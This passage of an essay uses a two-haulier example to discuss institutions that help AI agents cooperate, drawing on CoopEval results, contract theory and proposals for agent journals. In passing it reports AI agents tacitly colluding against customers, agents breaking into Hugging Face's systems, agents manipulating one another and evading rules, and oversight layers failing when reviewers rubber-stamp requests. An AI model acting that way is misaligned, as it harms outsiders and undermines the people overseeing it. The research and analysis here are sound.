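Chan and colleagues discuss "oversight layers", software that detects when an agent's action needs review and lets a person or another program step in. The software could record who approved what. It works only as long as reviewers examine the requests carefully, and a manager who gets two hundred a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

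The Leeds firm's records would not show that the pallets were still in Bristol. Chan and colleagues therefore propose letting agents report incidents that involve other agents. These reports could also cover agents that run on their owners' computers, where no provider can monitor them. But a rival's agents could file a thousand false complaints in a minute. Linking each report to an identified firm would discourage this. Firms may also be reluctant to report their own failures, but confidential reporting, as used in aviation, makes them more willing.

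Because agents act so quickly, people may discover a problem only after it has happened hundreds of times. A rollback, which cancels or reverses what an agent did, can limit the damage. For example, the two firms could agree to reverse a payment if a neutral monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. But a rollback can't restore fish that has spoiled in the depot. Rollbacks may also make firms careless, since someone else has to undo their mistakes. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest charging users an insurance premium or part of the cost of the rollback.

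### Would agents act on a reputation?

If AI agents had lasting identities and reliable records, they could find out how a stranger had treated others, as traders could by asking the law merchant's judge. It is less clear whether they would use this information sensibly.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with six AI players built on models from 2024 and 2025. The players faced four games, including a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each can gain by defecting. The researchers told every player to maximise its own points, so each was like a loyal agent whose principal cared only about points. Without any institution, nearly all of them defected. The exception was the oldest model, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

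The researchers then added one institution at a time. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round and could see what each new partner had done in the previous three rounds. One version also showed them how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another round.

In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everybody defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The researchers could not run that simulation for reputation.

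| Institution | All six players equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 99.9% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these institutions can in principle support full cooperation, if reputation includes the partners' partners and the players are likely enough to play again. Yet reputation was the least effective. Players punished partners that had just defected by defecting against them 80 to 100 per cent of the time. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent in such a group has little reason to build a good reputation, since it would be treated better if it took a new identity.

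How a partner's earlier partners behaved matters because a partner that defected last round may have been punishing a cheat. A player that sees only the defection can't tell punishment from cheating. In theory the longer record solves this, but the players did slightly worse with it, perhaps because they had more to read. The difference between 23 and 32 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so the safest conclusion is that the extra information didn't help.

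These results may not hold for newer models, and the researchers ran each combination of players only three times. The test also gave reputation an unfair advantage, because no player could escape a bad one by changing its name. On this evidence, the two hauliers would do better to deal with each other every week than to rely on what strangers say about them.

### A contract that makes cooperation pay

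The hauliers could also change the payoffs by signing a contract. If one firm sells the space while the other carries the pallets, the seller would have to pay the other firm *t* hundred pounds.

| | Bristol carries the pallets | Bristol sells the space |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds carries the pallets | 3, 3 | *t*, 5 − *t* |
| Leeds sells the space | 5 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If Bristol carries the pallets, Leeds gets 3 by carrying them too and 5 − *t* by selling the space, so it should carry them if *t* is greater than 2. If Bristol sells the space, Leeds gets *t* by carrying the pallets and 1 by selling, so it should carry them if *t* is greater than 1. Any payment above £200 therefore makes carrying the pallets the better choice whatever the other firm does.

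With a payment of £250, a firm that cheats keeps £250 instead of the £300 it would have earned honestly. A firm whose partner cheats gets £250, which is more than the £100 it would have made by also cheating. Neither agent has to trust the other, and neither firm pays anything if both carry the pallets.

All this assumes that the contract always catches cheats. If it catches only half of them, the payment has to exceed £400 to have the same effect on average. But a larger payment also does more harm when an innocent firm is charged by mistake.

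Someone also has to collect the money from a firm that cheats. Each firm could deposit £250 in advance with an escrow service, which holds the money until the job is done. Nobody then needs to use force, because the service already has the money. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain and makes payments automatically, could do the same job. Chan and colleagues note that such programs are of little use without a reliable digital source of information about the world. Here, a person or sensor would have to report whether the pallets were on the lorry, and both firms would have to trust that report.

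The AI players in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment wrote contracts, voted on them, and then decided whether to accept the winner. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. The experiment enforced every contract the players accepted. The results show that the models can often design and agree to a good contract, but not how they would behave if a player could avoid paying.

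The players also divided the gains unevenly. On the scale in the table of results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent under contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning earned 114 per cent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice", but a haulier might reasonably call an agent disloyal if it gave away the firm's profits.

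Contracts can even hinder cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, where contracts were the only institution that failed to solve the game for the two weakest models, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated.

### Handing the decision to someone else

A mediator can achieve much the same without payments. Tewolde and colleagues define a mediator as a third party that makes decisions for the agents who ask it to, and announces beforehand what it will decide. Suppose a dispatch service offers to manage the hauliers' lorries. If both firms sign up, it will have both lorries carry the pallets. If only one signs up, it will sell that firm's space. The table shows what the Leeds firm gets.

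| What Bristol does | Leeds signs up | Leeds sells the space itself | Leeds carries the pallets itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs up | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sells the space itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carries the pallets itself | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Leeds never does worse by signing up, and it does better if Bristol signs up too. But if each firm expects the other to sell its space, neither gains anything by signing up, so both might decline. Contracts can fail in the same way, since a contract has no effect if the firms expect each other to reject it.

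Mediators worked less well than contracts, mainly because two weak models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to sign up. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that letting the mediator decide was its best choice, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Once users switched to better models, mediators worked as well as contracts.

The mediators in the experiment always did what they promised. A real dispatch service would control both firms' lorries, and might favour the larger customer or break down on a busy day. It could not force the firms to stay, so their main protection would be to leave, but this would protect them little if every other haulier used the same service.

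### When the contract does not say

One Friday, snow closes the motorway. The Leeds lorry can get home only by a steep road that is unsafe with a full load, so its agent leaves Bristol's pallets behind. The Bristol lorry left before the snow and carried Leeds's pallets as agreed. A contract that mentions only who carried what would require Leeds to pay £250, but the firms may not have meant the payment to apply in such weather.

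*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer and seller probably didn't intend to require delivery if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten. The paper is mainly about the instructions people give AI systems, but it draws on research into why contracts between people have gaps, and the same reasons apply to the hauliers.

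People may fail to think of something, or decide that a rare event isn't worth a clause. They may leave out a condition that no court could verify, such as whether a driver honestly thought a road was too dangerous. They may also stay silent for strategic reasons. If the Bristol firm knows that its depot will close for repairs in March, it may not suggest a clause about closures, because that would reveal a weakness during negotiations.

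Some gaps are deliberate. The firms may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may leave the question to a third party who can decide once the facts are known.

AI agents could write longer contracts than people do, and more cheaply. That would remove some gaps, but far from all. Suppose the firms think of twenty things that could go wrong, each with an independent 1 per cent chance on any given Friday. At least one will happen on about 18 per cent of Fridays. There are more than a million combinations of the twenty, and the firms would have to agree on how each one affects the payment. The contract would still not cover problems they hadn't thought of.

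Honesty does not fill the gap either. The Leeds agent may sincerely believe the clause was never meant for snow, while the Bristol agent sincerely believes a careful haulier would have checked the forecast and left earlier. Neither is a good judge of its own case, a problem Madison warned about.

People usually have help with this because, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* stresses, law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. For example, hauliers in a region might all understand that nobody pays when the police have closed the road. Agents could look up such a default if a trade association or a Model Specification Institution had published it. In this case, though, the motorway was closed but another road was open, and the default might not cover that.

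An arbitrator could then decide what the contract required. Unlike the dispatch service, she would have no control over the lorries and would act only after something had gone wrong. She would not need force either, because she could tell the escrow service who should get the £250.

Force becomes harder to avoid when the loss is larger than the deposit. Suppose the pallets held £8,000 worth of medicine that spoiled in the depot, and the arbitrator finds the Leeds firm responsible. If the firm is conscientious, it will pay, and so will its insurer. If it would rather disappear than pay, it will pay only if a court can seize its property. The firms could each deposit £8,000 to avoid depending on a court, but a small haulier may not be able to afford that every Friday.

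### Agreements against everyone else

Agreements that hold can harm people outside them. Suppose the two firms are the only ones that carry goods between Leeds and Bristol, and each must choose whether to keep its prices high or undercut the other. If the payoffs are the same as before, a contract that makes a firm pay more than £200 for undercutting will keep both prices high. Together, the firms gain £400 a week at their customers' expense.

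All the other institutions would help firms keep an agreement not to undercut each other. Identities would stop a firm from undercutting under another name, and shared records would reveal any secret discounts. An arbitrator could decide whether a disputed discount broke the agreement.

Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, but they didn't test it. Chan and colleagues also warn that agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders, including people who are less able to use such technology. An escrow service could refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, and a competition authority could inspect the service's records. These measures would not be enough if agents can collude without a contract. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, cite research in which AI agents in competitive markets tacitly colluded and divided the market between them without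 being told to.

### Trying out institutions on AI agents

Törnberg proposes seven principles for designing institutions that would help AI agents cooperate, reach reliable judgements and stay accountable to people. He takes them from research on human institutions, including Ostrom's work, and illustrates them with scientific journals in which AI agents write and review papers.

| Principle | What a journal might do | What could go wrong |
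|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Require operators to review papers before submitting their own | Agents write superficial reviews or approve one another's work |
| Accountable authority | Choose editors by their performance and allow independent appeals | Editors reward conformity, or appeals repeat the same bias |
| Separate functions | Judge whether a paper is sound separately from how important it is | The separate decisions become harder to coordinate |
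| Independent perspectives | Use reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different kinds of model | The reviewers still share some errors |
| Criticism and correction | Reward people and agents for replicating results and finding mistakes | Pointless challenges crowd out useful ones |
| Human direction | Let people set the goals and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever is easy to measure |
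| Learning and adaptation | Compare different rules and revise them | Agents develop habits that get round the new rules |

The rule about reviewing shows how such an institution could cope with agents that come and go. If every paper needs three reviews, an operator whose agents submit 100 papers has to supply 300 reviews. The operator still owes those reviews after deleting the agents and starting new ones.

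These principles are proposals, and Törnberg does not test them experimentally. He stresses that what works for people may not work for AI agents, which may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. The reputation results are an example, since people in an earlier experiment that Tewolde and colleagues cite tended to give more when the return would come from someone else.

Törnberg suggests giving populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. One population might have to review papers in order to publish, while the other could choose whether to review. Researchers could plant errors in some papers and count how many each population found. This would avoid a problem with the evidence from villages, where the communities with good rules may also have had more trust to begin with.

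The effect of one rule can also depend on another. A duty to review might improve a journal that has independent appeals but harm one where friendly editors approve everything. Testing every combination of three rules would take eight versions of the journal. Lee and colleagues similarly propose treating rules as settings that researchers can adjust. They caution that a rule may work in a small group but fail in a large one, as when agents get around turn-taking by flooding a channel with messages.

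Törnberg wants researchers to measure what AI agents achieve separately from whether they keep to the purposes people have set. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems would have scored well on achievement but badly on keeping to those purposes. He has also set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that follows five of his principles and logs its decisions publicly, but he has not yet reported any results from it.

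Few of these institutions exist outside the laboratory. Ruan compared OpenClaw, a large network of independently run AI agents, with a list of 64 functions that a society's institutions might perform, and found evidence for at most 19 per cent of them. The figure depends heavily on the list, which Ruan derived from a sociological theory, but the pattern is plausible. Developers had built many tools that let agents communicate and make payments, but almost none for governing them.

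Tewolde and colleagues' experiment is already a small version of what Törnberg has in mind, because it kept the models and games the same and changed only the institution. It is good evidence that contracts and mediators can help self-interested agents cooperate when someone reliable enforces the contracts and runs the mediator. It provides little evidence about identity, records or arbitration, because its players could not take a new name, refuse to pay or argue about what a contract meant. Its games also had no customers for the players to exploit. Future experiments would need to include some, because a price-fixing agreement looks like successful cooperation if researchers count only its members' earnings.
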